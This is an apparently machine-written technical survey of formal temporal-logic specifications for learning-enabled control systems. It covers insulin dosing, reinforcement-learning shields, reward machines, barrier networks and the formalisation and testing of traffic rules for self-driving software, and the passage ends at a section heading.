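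A network that predicts glucose accurately can still be dangerous when used to choose insulin doses. Patients usually take a large dose just before eating, and the meal then raises their glucose. If the data doesn't record the meal, a network may learn that insulin raises glucose. An optimiser that uses this network could respond to hypoglycaemia by giving more insulin. Kushner and colleagues therefore specified that more insulin must lower the predicted glucose if all other inputs stay the same. They checked this property by computing bounds on the network's output over ranges of inputs. Networks trained in the standard way violated it despite high accuracy, but a different training method produced networks that satisfied it with little loss of accuracy.

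A training penalty may not be enough to enforce such a rule. In *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* (2022), networks trained with a penalty for breaking the insulin rule still broke it by a large margin, as did ordinary networks, while networks with a built-in constraint barely broke it. KnowSafe also uses penalties, so an engineer would have to check its doses against the STL rules during operation.

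Some learned components have already been tested in patients. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) report a trial of a network that detects meals and doses insulin for them. The network detected 83.3% of meals, but about one in six of its detections was false, and insulin given for a meal the patient has not eaten can cause hypoglycaemia.

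Another system, AIDANET, uses a small network to imitate an existing dosing algorithm. According to the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, six adults used it for a week. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of its small doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.032 units, and the doses did not differ when glucose was below 70. As with the Safety Nets for collision avoidance, close agreement with the original algorithm would not reveal mistakes in it.

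None of these studies reports a marketed pump that runs STL monitors, or a regulator that asks for temporal-logic formulas. Zhou and colleagues write that the FDA advises developers to reduce the risks from wrong sensor readings and wrong doses and to simulate their effects. A company could follow this advice with or without formulas.

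## A water tank and controllers trained under a specification

A training penalty like KnowSafe's makes a network more likely to follow STL rules but cannot force it to. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied both penalties and strict enforcement, mostly on small simulated systems where every step is easy to check.

In reinforcement learning, a controller (the agent) learns by trial and error. At each step, it observes the state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and over many runs it shifts towards the actions that led to the most reward. To find better actions, it has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not know yet. A typical algorithm might pick a random action in 5% of steps. This is harmless in a simulator, but on real equipment a random valve command can flood a room, and the agent may have to cause many floods before it learns to avoid them.

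Penalising accidents during training may not be enough to make a learned controller safe. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to visit checkpoints close to a gravity well without falling in. Crashing carried a strong penalty, but the reward for reaching checkpoints outweighed it, and the agent learned a strategy that was unsafe in 99.2% of runs. An agent in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reached a reasonable reward but kept violating its safety requirement throughout training.

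### The tank as a game

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, block dangerous actions with a shield, a component that a program computes from a specification and a model before training starts. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and has to learn how to save energy. The heater's consumption depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows beforehand, but the engineers do know the following:

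- Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, whatever the agent does.
- Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed.
- After every switch, the valve must keep its new position for at least three seconds, to limit wear.

The tank must never overflow or run dry. The specification is in LTL, with one step per second, and X means "at the next step":

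```
G (level > 0)  and  G (level < 100)
and  G ( (open and X closed) → (XX closed and XXX closed) )
and  G ( (closed and X open) → (XX open and XXX open) )
```

The second line requires a valve that closes at the next step to stay closed for the two steps after that.

To compute the shield, the program treats the problem as a safety game between the controller, which chooses the valve position, and the environment, which chooses the flows within their limits. The controller wins if the formula is never violated. A strategy that wins against every allowed sequence of flows also works with real water users, who are not trying to make the controller fail. The program starts with the set of all states that do not violate the formula. It then repeatedly removes every state from which the environment can force a move out of the set, whatever the controller does, until nothing changes. The remaining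 states form the winning region, from which the controller can stay safe forever.

The tank is simple enough to solve by hand. The level can rise by at most 2 litres per second, when inflow is at its maximum and nobody draws water. It can fall by at most 1 litre per second, and only while the valve is closed, because an open valve always supplies at least as much as flows out. Alshiekh and colleagues' model distinguishes levels below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 and above 99, so the level has to stay between 1 and 99. This gives the following winning region:

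| Valve position | Time in that position | Levels from which safety can still be kept |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 s | 1–95 |
| Open | 2 s | 1–97 |
| Open | 3 s or more | 1–99 |
| Closed | 1 s | 3–99 |
| Closed | 2 s | 2–99 |
| Closed | 3 s or more | 1–99 |

For example, a valve that has been open for one second must stay open for two more, and the level can rise by 4 litres in that time, so it must not be above 95 yet. An agent that opens the valve commits itself to three seconds of inflow. The highest level at which it may do so is therefore

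```
99 − 3·2 = 93 litres
```

and the lowest level at which it may close the valve is 1 + 3·1 = 4 litres. The published shield has the same two limits.

The shield blocks opening the valve at 94 litres, even though that level is still safe and opening the valve would usually be safe too. If the inflow were at its maximum, no later choice could prevent an overflow without breaking the switching rule.

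### Blocking a choice or correcting it

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of the safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. With the tank at 95 litres and the valve closed, a preemptive shield offers only "stay closed", while a post-posed shield keeps the valve closed if the agent chooses "open".

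A post-posed shield also works with a controller that has finished training, because the controller needs no information about the shield. During training, however, the designer must decide what the agent should learn from a corrected action. The designer can either penalize the unsafe action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the agent may keep choosing unsafe actions forever, since it isn't penalized for them. With either option, the shield must stay in place after training. The shield corrects one action at a time, whereas the Simplex architecture hands control to a fallback controller.

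Both kinds of shield can speed up learning, because the agent wastes no time on accidents. On the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues used a post-posed shield, which took less than a second to compute. Agents with and without the shield found an optimal strategy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In a simulated driving task, the unshielded agent was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In an Atari submarine game, the shield prevented all violations but did not change the learning speed.

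In a test where a robot had to avoid a moving opponent, the agent could rank three actions, and the shield carried out the highest-ranked safe one. This let the agent learn about up to four actions in one step. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment when the shield corrected its action found the best route. The others settled for a worse one.

### What the shield guarantees

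If the tank starts in the winning region and always behaves as the model allows, the shield guarantees that the system satisfies the formula at every step, during and after training, whichever learning algorithm chooses the actions. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available, and that it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation.

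If the water pressure rises and the inflow reaches 3 litres per second, the shield allows the agent to open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank overflows within three seconds. The shield may also stop protecting the tank before then. The controller only has to be correct in environments that fit the model, so the game counts any behaviour that the model rules out as a win for the controller. A jump from 93 to 96 litres in one second is such a win, and the shield permits every action from then on. An engineer should therefore make this event trigger an alarm and a fallback.

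Like the stop-sign proof, the guarantee depends on a correct sensor. A sensor that reads 3 litres too low would let the agent open the valve at 96 litres.

### Shields for continuous motion

The tank game has 602 states, but a car or a robot has infinitely many. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) lists this as a limitation of the original method and describes the time needed to compute a safe replacement action as an open problem.

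In *Uppaal Coshy*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) divide the state space into grid cells and play the game on those cells. In their example, a player must keep a ball bouncing and can hit it every 0.1 s if it is at least 4 m above the ground. For each cell and action, the tool must determine which cells the ball can reach next. It approximates this by simulating the ball from regularly spaced points in the cell and recording the cells it reaches.

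Simulation makes the tool easy to apply, but it may miss a cell the ball can reach, and the shield may then allow an action it should block. Users can run more simulations and test the finished shield statistically, but this gives statistical evidence, not a proof. Users also have to decide how to treat states outside the grid. If they count leaving the grid as safe, the shield lets the player hit a fast ball, which the stricter version would forbid.

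Statistical tests of this kind are more convincing on fresh data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one dataset to enlarge the region that the shield treats as safe and another to certify the enlarged region before the shield uses it.

### Shields for uncertain dynamics

A shield with a cautious model blocks many harmless actions. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, let the shield relax as it learns about the system. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point on the track. The agent commands an acceleration u, but the train's actual acceleration is θ·u + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. If B is the strongest braking command, the shield can count on a deceleration of only θ_low·B − φ_high, where θ_low and φ_high are the current bounds on the constants.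 At speed v, it must therefore allow for a braking distance of

```
v² / ( 2·(θ_low·B − φ_high) )
```

For a train moving at 20 m/s with B = 1 m/s², the shield must allow 333 m for braking if the initial bounds are θ ≥ 0.7 and φ ≤ 0.1. If measurements later tighten the bounds to θ ≥ 0.9 and φ ≤ 0.02, 227 m is enough, and the agent may brake later.

A person proves the shield safe once, for all values of the bounds, so the train does not need a new proof after each measurement. The guarantee is probabilistic because the measurements are noisy, and it assumes that the noise and the dynamics have the stated form. If wet rails changed θ during the journey, the earlier measurements would no longer give valid bounds.

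Other systems behave randomly, with probabilities the engineer does not know. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) estimates each probability from samples, puts an interval around it and computes the shield for the worst values in the intervals. The shield keeps the probability of a violation below a chosen limit, with 95% confidence in the experiments. Shields that used the best estimates without intervals often exceeded the limit when samples were scarce. With very few samples, however, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. The method also needs samples of every action in every relevant state, including dangerous ones, so the samples came from a simulator.

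Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues try to do without such a simulator by learning the probabilities, the shield and the strategy together. They found that a cautious early shield can keep the agent away from safe regions, so the agent never collects the data that would show they are safe. They therefore let the agent's random exploratory actions bypass the shield. As a result, the shield reduces violations during training but does not rule them out.

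Their experiments also show that a shield's effect depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky one with a higher reward, then follows it for 100 steps. Shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of runs ended unsafely. Shields that looked 100 steps ahead prevented all unsafe endings but reduced the reward by almost half.

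*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) covers systems whose hidden properties change between runs. Its shield infers these properties from recent behaviour and uses conformal prediction to filter actions. The shield consistently reduced violations in simulation, but the theoretical guarantee bounds only the average rate of violations, under assumptions about how the system measures them.

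### The robustness value as a reward

An engineer can make the formula the goal of training instead of guarding the agent from outside. The simplest way is to use the robustness value as the reward, so that the agent learns to satisfy the formula by as wide a margin as possible.

*Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this training produces only a tendency to satisfy the formula. Training may get stuck at a strategy that is better than similar ones but still violates the formula, and a strategy that works in training may fail from a new starting point.

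In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) point out another problem with averaging. An agent that maximises average robustness may choose a strategy with a few excellent runs over one with many acceptable runs. Suppose one strategy satisfies the formula in every run with a margin of 1, while another has a margin of 10 in 40% of runs and −3 in the rest. The second strategy's average is 0.4·10 − 0.6·3 = 2.2, so the agent chooses it even though it violates the formula in most runs.

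The robustness value also depends on the past, while most learning algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the present state and action. To meet a deadline, the agent therefore needs a clock or a record of recent states as part of its input, and the record becomes very large when a requirement covers a long time window.

### Reward machines

Bozkurt and colleagues solve the memory problem with a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks the run and gives the agent its reward. Their program translates the STL formula into an automaton with clocks. For the cruise control, the automaton would start a clock when the gap falls below 10 m and check that the gap exceeds 15 m before the clock reaches three seconds. The agent receives the automaton's state and clocks along with the gap, so its input includes how much time is left.

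The machine pays a small reward r whenever the automaton is in an accepting state, which roughly means that no obligation is outstanding, and discounts later rewards by a factor of 1 − r. An agent that is in an accepting state at every step therefore earns

```
r + (1 − r)·r + (1 − r)²·r + ... = 1
```

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that any strategy with an expected total reward of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. Engineers can seldom use this guarantee, because no finite number of test runs can show that the expected total is exactly 1, and many good strategies do not reach it. Steps in a non-accepting state give no reward and multiply all later rewards by 1 − r². With r = 0.1, a task that takes ten such steps has a total reward of at most 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, even if the agent completes it every time. The machine also gives smaller rewards when a quantity is close to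 its threshold, to encourage a safety margin.

In practice, the reward machine makes an agent more likely to satisfy the formula but does not guarantee that it will. In simulated tasks with long time windows, Bozkurt and colleagues' agents learned faster and satisfied the formula more often than agents trained on robustness values.

### A barrier inside the network

Liu and colleagues build the requirement into the controller. Their method uses barrier functions. A barrier function b is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region, and the controller may choose only actions that keep

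```
rate of change of b ≥ −p·b     (with p > 0)
```

The closer the system is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, so it never crosses. The last layer of the network, called BarrierNet, solves a small optimisation problem at each step. It starts from the action proposed by the earlier layers and finds the best one that satisfies all the barrier conditions and the motor limits. Because the layer is differentiable, gradients can pass through it during training, so the network learns to work with the barrier before it is put into operation.

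A barrier that moves with time can enforce a deadline. Suppose that a robot is 8 m from a target and must get within 1 m of it in ten seconds. The layer can require

```
distance ≤ 9 − 0.82·t
```

The robot starts within the limit, which is initially 9 m. The limit shrinks to 4.9 m after five seconds and 0.8 m after ten, so a robot that always stays within it meets the deadline. Training adjusts how the limit shrinks so that the robot doesn't have to move quickly early on.

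This gives a guarantee for every starting state the theorem covers, provided that the equations of motion are known and correct, the optimisation problem has a solution at every step, and the formula belongs to a restricted part of STL. That part excludes "or", "until" and nested temporal operators, so the cruise-control requirement does not qualify. The theorem also assumes that the barrier condition holds at every instant, but the layer computes an action at intervals and holds it constant in between, and short intervals reduce this mismatch but do not eliminate it.

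The second condition is the hardest to meet, because barriers can conflict with one another or require more than the motors can deliver. Liu and colleagues therefore include the optimisation problem's feasibility in the score that training maximises, and prove a condition under which a solution exists. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, combine barrier functions with ordinary reinforcement learning so that the agent satisfies its STL tasks throughout training, including visits to targets that move in unknown ways. They have tested the method only in simulation.

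### Learning from a verifier's counterexamples

A verifier can also help train a controller. *Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties* (Ravanbakhsh, Sankaranarayanan and Seshia, 2019) trains a simple, fast controller to replace a slow one that plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. The requirement is that the system eventually reaches a goal region.

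1. The learner proposes a controller that agrees with all the examples collected so far.
2. The verifier accepts it or returns a run that never reaches the goal.
3. A program searches this run for a state in which the proposed controller's action is one that the slow controller would not accept.
4. The slow controller supplies the whole range of acceptable actions for that state, and the learner adds it to the examples.

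Allowing a range of actions instead of a single one leaves more controllers to choose from, which helps the learner find a simple one. If the loop succeeds, the controller provably satisfies the requirement, provided that the verifier never accepts a controller that violates it.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues have no such verifier for nonlinear systems, so they use a falsifier instead. If a million or more trials from well-chosen starting states produce no counterexample, they conclude that the controller likely satisfies the requirement. Their experiments therefore provide extensive test evidence, but not the guarantee described in the theorem. They also train the controller on mathematical models, because running the counterexamples could destroy a real vehicle.

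Dang (2023), in *Formal Design of Cyber-Physical Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, applies a similar loop to neural networks and STL. A falsification tool finds a run in which the network violates the formula, the original controller provides the actions it would have taken from that situation, and the network trains on the new data. Dang stops when a sufficiently large number of scenarios produces no counterexample, so this network too tends to satisfy its specification but is not guaranteed to.

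### Satisfying the formula and missing its purpose

All of these methods take the formula as given, and an agent that maximises a score will exploit any omission in it. The cruise-control requirement, for example, specifies what must happen after the gap falls below 10 m, but not how small the gap may become.

Suppose one car follows at a steady 10.5 m. Its robustness value is 0.5, because it stays half a metre above the threshold. Another car repeatedly closes to 5 m and then brakes hard, always getting back to 16 m within three seconds of the gap falling below 11 m. Its robustness value is 1, because it recovers to one metre more than the required 15 m. An agent trained on this value would learn to drive like the second car, although the engineer wrote the formula to prevent tailgating. A shield computed from the same formula would allow this driving, and a proof would confirm that the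 car meets its requirement. The engineer can repair the formula by adding that the gap must never fall below 8 m, but only after noticing the problem.

Bozkurt and colleagues' test task contains a clause with a similar loophole. After visiting either of two target regions, the agent must return to the centre within 30 steps. An agent could satisfy this clause alone by never visiting a target, but another clause requires it to visit both.

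The return clause also contains what is presumably a misprint. The text describes the centre as the positions between −2 and 2, but the printed conditions require the position to be both at least 2 and at most −2. No position satisfies both, and a program would apply the conditions as printed, so an agent could satisfy the clause only by staying away from the targets.

The formula for the water tank is correct but incomplete, because it omits people's need for hot water. If heating a fuller tank uses more energy, an agent rewarded for saving energy will learn to keep only a few litres in the tank. It will never overflow the tank, run it dry or wear out the valve, but the first person to shower will use up all the hot water.

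## Self-driving cars, traffic rules and the step from simulation to the road

Unlike the engineers of a water tank, who have to think of every requirement themselves, engineers of self-driving cars can start from traffic law, which already covers junctions, fog and overtaking. But legislators wrote it for human drivers, who fill in distances and deadlines by common sense. To express the law as formulas, engineers have to specify those distances and deadlines as numbers.

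### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that the company Mobileye proposed in 2017. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), it promises zero accidents if every car follows the rules. One rule is to stay far enough behind the car in front to stop if it brakes abruptly.

RSS calculates this distance from a worst case. The front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car keeps accelerating during its response time and only then brakes, at a rate it can be relied on to achieve. The safe distance is how far the rear car travels minus how far the front car travels, or zero if that is negative:

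```
v·r + a·r²/2 + (v + a·r)²/(2·b) − w²/(2·B)
```

Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, r is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b is the braking it guarantees, and B is the front car's hardest braking. If both cars drive at 20 m/s, with r = 1 s, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the distance is

```
20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m
```

The result depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the rear car can guarantee 8 m/s² as well, 26.25 m is enough, but if it can guarantee only 3 m/s², it needs 76.7 m. A gap of 56.5 m at 20 m/s is 2.8 seconds of driving, and in dense traffic other drivers would keep moving into it. *Algorithmic Ethics* describes the line in RSS between assertive and aggressive driving as a social one, so engineers cannot choose these values from physics alone.

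Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, translated the rule into STL. With the numbers above, and with "safe" meaning that the gap exceeds the safe distance, their formula is

```
G ( (safe and X not safe)  →  X response )

response =  safe R[0,1) (rear acceleration ≤ 2 and front acceleration ≥ −8)
       and  safe R[1,∞) (rear acceleration ≤ −4 and front acceleration ≥ −8)
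```

X again means "at the next step". R ("release") means that the condition on its right must hold until the one on its left becomes true. When the gap becomes too short, the rear car has one second in which it may still accelerate at up to 2 m/s². After that, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again.

The formula therefore allows short gaps. If another car cuts in 20 m ahead, the rear car breaks the rule only if it fails to respond. The full version also includes sideways distance, because two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways.

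The encoding needed two repairs. The formula is triggered by a change from safe to unsafe, so it would miss a recording that begins with the cars already too close. Hekmatnejad and colleagues added a clause for that case. The formula also constrains the front car, so it is false if the front car brakes at 9 m/s², even when the rear car behaves correctly. For tests of a single car, *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2020) kept only the conditions on that car. A search guided by the new formulas looks for runs in which the tested car responds badly, whereas a search for collisions alone also returns runs in which another car swerves into it.

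The formula uses only measurements of how the cars move, not commands inside the controller, so it applies equally to a human driver, a hand-written program or a neural network. When Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied it to recordings of motorway traffic, human drivers rarely broke the rules, even with an assumed response time of only half a second.

### From a traffic law to a formula

RSS was mathematical from the start. Ordinary traffic law takes more interpretation, as Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *LawBreaker*, found when they formalised China's road traffic regulations in a language based on STL. Article 38 prohibits vehicles from passing a red light, with an exception for right turns. The main part of their formula is

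```
G ( (light is red and stop line or junction within 2 m and not turning right)
    →  F[0,3] speed < 0.5 )
```

Sun and colleagues added the 2 m distance and the deadline of 3, which are not in the law and which users can change. If the deadline is in seconds, a car can satisfy the formula and still pass a red light. For example, a car that reaches the 2 m mark at 5 m/s and brakes at 2.5 m/s² stops two seconds later, 3 m past the stop line.

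The formula for the green-light rule is stricter than the law. The law allows vehicles to pass on green, but the formula requires a car near the junction to be moving within two time steps if nobody else has priority. Under the formula, a car that waits too long at a green light therefore counts as breaking the law.

Some rules have no obvious translation into a formula. Article 42 tells drivers at a flashing yellow light to pay attention and pass "after confirming safety". A formula can refer to speeds, distances and who has priority, but not to whether a driver has confirmed anything, so an engineer has to choose a substitute, such as whether the junction is empty. Sun and colleagues wrote a formula for this article and mention that users can add pedestrians to it. They gave up on Article 65, which requires drivers to obey ferry staff, and on two rules about priority on mountain roads.

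They could express 57 of the 60 rules that affect a self-driving car. They could test only 24, mostly because the simulator's maps lacked necessary features such as railway crossings and arrow-shaped traffic lights. They could not test any of the 12 motorway rules.

Engineers can also look for the missing numbers in court decisions. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) describes a formalisation of German motorway rules that draws on the traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court rulings.

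### Ranking rules that conflict

A car sometimes has to break a traffic rule to avoid a crash, for example by leaving its lane, so a planner that rules out every illegal path in advance could discard the only safe one. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a solution called a rulebook, which ranks the rules by priority. A path fails if another possible path would have violated only lower-priority rules.

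For example, the Singaporean handbook has rules about parked vehicles and double white lines. Suppose a badly parked vehicle leaves too little room to follow both, and engineers rank the rules in this order: keep one metre from the parked vehicle, do not cross the line, and arrive on time.

| Path | One metre of clearance | Stays behind the line | Arrives on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | no | yes | yes |
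| Cross the line | yes | no | yes |
| Wait | yes | yes | no |

Only waiting passes the test, because it violates only the lowest rule, so the car follows its rulebook and waits until somebody moves the parked vehicle. If the engineers rank arriving on time above not crossing the line, crossing passes instead, but the car might then also cross merely to save time, so they would need further rules about when crossing is acceptable. A strict ranking also treats any violation of a higher rule, however small, as worse than any violation of a lower one.

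Planning with ranked rules is still a research topic. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies the idea to STL.

### Searching for ways to break the law

Sun and colleagues used LawBreaker to test two versions of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. LawBreaker first splits each formula into the different ways a car can violate it. At a yellow light, for example, a car can wait on the stop line until the light turns red, or drive through even though it had room to stop. A genetic algorithm then varies the traffic, weather and time of day, using robustness values to search for each violation separately.

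The software violated 14 of the 24 testable rules, and 173 of the generated tests ended in accidents. Some cars sped through yellow lights or misjudged the distance to a bus while overtaking. Others stood still at green lights, and one kept driving in circles because it missed a lane change. The search covered on average about 23 of 82 possible kinds of violation per run, only slightly more than the 20 covered by random tests.

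These figures need careful interpretation. Apollo could not have obeyed the fog rule, which requires fog lights and hazard lights, because it offered no way to switch either on. An accident also counted towards a rule whenever it occurred in the same run as a violation of that rule, whether or not one caused the other. However, errors in perception cannot explain the failures, because the simulator gave Apollo the true positions of all vehicles and pedestrians.

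Apollo 6.0 violated 14 rules and had 96 accidents, while the older Apollo 5.0 violated 12 and had 77. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to a deep-learning model that 6.0 uses in its decisions, which they say makes it drive more aggressively. Version 5.0 is entirely hand-programmed. The versions may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning.

### Correcting the planned path

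In a later study by the same group, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, used the formulas to correct Apollo while it drives. Apollo consists of modules that exchange messages. One plans a path for the next few seconds, and another turns the path into steering and braking. REDriver sits between them and works as follows:

1. Combine the planned path with Apollo's predictions for other vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights into a trace of the near future.
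2. Compute the robustness value. If it is above a threshold θ, pass the plan on unchanged.
3. Otherwise, find the earliest moment at which the value falls below θ.
4. Compute how strongly each quantity at that moment affects the value, using a smooth version of the minimum and maximum.
5. Change the most influential quantity that the car controls, and pass on the corrected plan.

In one example, Apollo plans to cross the stop line just as the light turns red. Six seconds ahead, the car would be 8.15 m from the line, 6.15 m more than the 2 m in the formula. That margin is 3.85 below the threshold θ = 10, so REDriver divides 3.85 by the slope of 0.5 and moves that point of the path back by 7.7 m.

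The correction changes only part of the planned path, so the new plan has the car cover 3.3 m in one two-second interval and 16.6 m in the next, which is too abrupt for a comfortable ride. Sun and colleagues accept this because they treat the planner as a black box, and Apollo soon replaces each plan anyway.

They replayed scenarios in which Apollo was known to violate the law. REDriver raised the share of lawful runs above half for seven of the 14 rules. The simulator could not support the other seven, for instance because its car ignored the command to switch on the fog lights. The table shows how many of 100 runs at each of three junctions satisfied the traffic-light rules:

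| Junction | Apollo alone | θ = 0 | θ = 0.6 | θ = 0.9 | θ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 98 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 26 | 91 | 96 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 | 42 | 43 |

With θ = 0, REDriver acts only when the plan already contains a violation, which is often too late. The sudden drop at θ = 1.0 occurs because REDriver starts "repairing" lawful plans. Many of these have a robustness value of exactly 1, probably because traffic-light colours and yes-or-no quantities enter the formula as whole numbers. At the single-direction junction, the share of plans REDriver changed jumped from under 4% to 43%. Raising the threshold slightly to be more cautious would therefore have made the car much worse. At the T-junction, Apollo often issued an emergency stop in heavy traffic, which overrides any planned path.

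The corrections took less than 12 milliseconds each and moved the path by less than a metre on average. At the double-lined junction, the average journey time fell from 71 to about 45 seconds, because Apollo without REDriver had been hesitating at green lights, which violates the formula, and REDriver made it go.

Much of the improvement at the first two junctions therefore came from making an overcautious car less cautious. That may well be better driving, but it is not obviously safer, and the evaluation counts formula violations rather than collisions. REDriver also assumes accurate sensor data.

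A successor, *ProbGuard* (2025), aims to predict how likely a violation is. It handles rules of the form "whenever s happens, t must follow within K steps". A counter starts when s happens and stops when t does. If K steps pass first, the counter enters a violation state, so the monitor only has to estimate how likely the counter is to reach that state.

In *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026) build the formula into the planner. Their planner samples many possible plans, favours those that satisfy barrier conditions derived from the formula, and corrects the resulting plan if it violates them. They prove that a controller that enforces the exact barrier condition satisfies the formula, but their implementation uses an approximation of that condition. They tested it on simulated Mars rovers and a simulated quadcopter,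 not on cars.

### A hesitating pedestrian, in simulation and on a track

All of these results come from simulators. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran the same tests in simulation and on a closed track in California to find out whether such results hold for a real car. They used a Lincoln saloon running Apollo 3.5 and built a detailed digital copy of the track from laser scans and photographs.

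In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops in the road and then walks on. A program in the scene language Scenic varied when the pedestrian starts (after 7 to 15 s), how far they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 s). The specification was

```
G ( distance > 2.5 )
```

with the distance in metres between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre and its side only 0.95 m, so the formula demands 40 cm of space in front of the car but about 1.5 m beside it.

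About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs violated the formula. Fremont and colleagues plotted the robustness values against the three parameters and saw one main cluster of failures. They chose seven tests for the track: two failures from the cluster, three safe runs close to it ("marginal"), and two safe runs surrounded by other safe runs. They left out another group of failures because the track equipment could not easily reproduce it. A dummy on a motorised platform played the pedestrian. Setting up took eight people half a day, and the runs took another half day.

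| Verdict in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Runs that violated the formula on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe but marginal | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator's unsafe verdict held in five of eight real runs (62.5%), including one in which the car hit the dummy, and its safe verdict held in 14 of 15 (93.3%). If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 24–91% and 68–100%. The runs were repeats of seven tests, so they are not fully independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

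The simulation was clearly useful for choosing tests, since randomly chosen cases would probably have produced mostly safe runs. It was much less reliable as a measure of safety. The marginal test that failed had a minimum distance of 5.85 m in simulation and 1.94 m on the track. One of the "clearly safe" tests came within 29 cm of violating the formula. Five runs of another test had minimum distances from 3.4 to 14.4 m, although the intended conditions were identical.

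Part of this variation came from the experiment. The platform could not start the dummy automatically, so somebody watched a countdown and started it by hand. GPS errors also shifted the car's starting position. To remove the timing errors, Fremont and colleagues extracted the actual parameters from four track runs and re-simulated each one five times. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. Simplified laser data and different computer hardware may also have contributed. Apollo also added variation, because even the five simulations of a single test differed from one another.

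The Skorokhod metric measures the difference between a simulated trace and a real one as their worst deviation in either space or time. If engineers could prove that the real trace always stays within a known Skorokhod distance of the simulated one, a large enough safety margin in simulation would guarantee safety on the road. The measured distances were 5 to 11 (in metres or seconds), but the largest margin among the seven chosen simulations was 3.45 m, so none of them could provide that guarantee.

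The team also replayed the six violations in a tool that displays what Apollo perceived, predicted and planned. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the remaining four, its planner kept switching between giving way and going first. The planner was presumably hand-written, since even the one in the later version 5.0 was. Most of these failures therefore probably did not come from a learned component.

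### Driving models without intermediate steps

The replay was possible because Apollo's modules exchange human-readable messages. An end-to-end driving model is a single network that turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. It may have no separate list of pedestrians, predicted movements or traffic-light colours. In that case, the model contains no explicit data for checking a formula about the stop line. REDriver could not run on such a model without major changes.

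Testing is less affected, because a simulator records every object's position and a test track can be equipped to measure it. Engineers can therefore use LawBreaker's formulas or the 2.5 m rule to test an end-to-end model as easily as a modular one. The results would show that the car came too close, but not whether it failed to detect the pedestrian or misjudged them.

On the road, a monitor needs its own perception system to measure the other car's distance and speed. If the model outputs a path, the monitor can check that path against what it perceives. Sun and colleagues mention an earlier design in which a network steers directly from laser data, while a separate check measures the distance to obstacles on the current path and applies the emergency brake. This works for collisions, but a rule about priority at junctions requires the monitor to recognise traffic lights, lanes and right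 of way. The monitor then needs much of the modular system that the network was meant to replace.

### Which companies and authorities use formal rules

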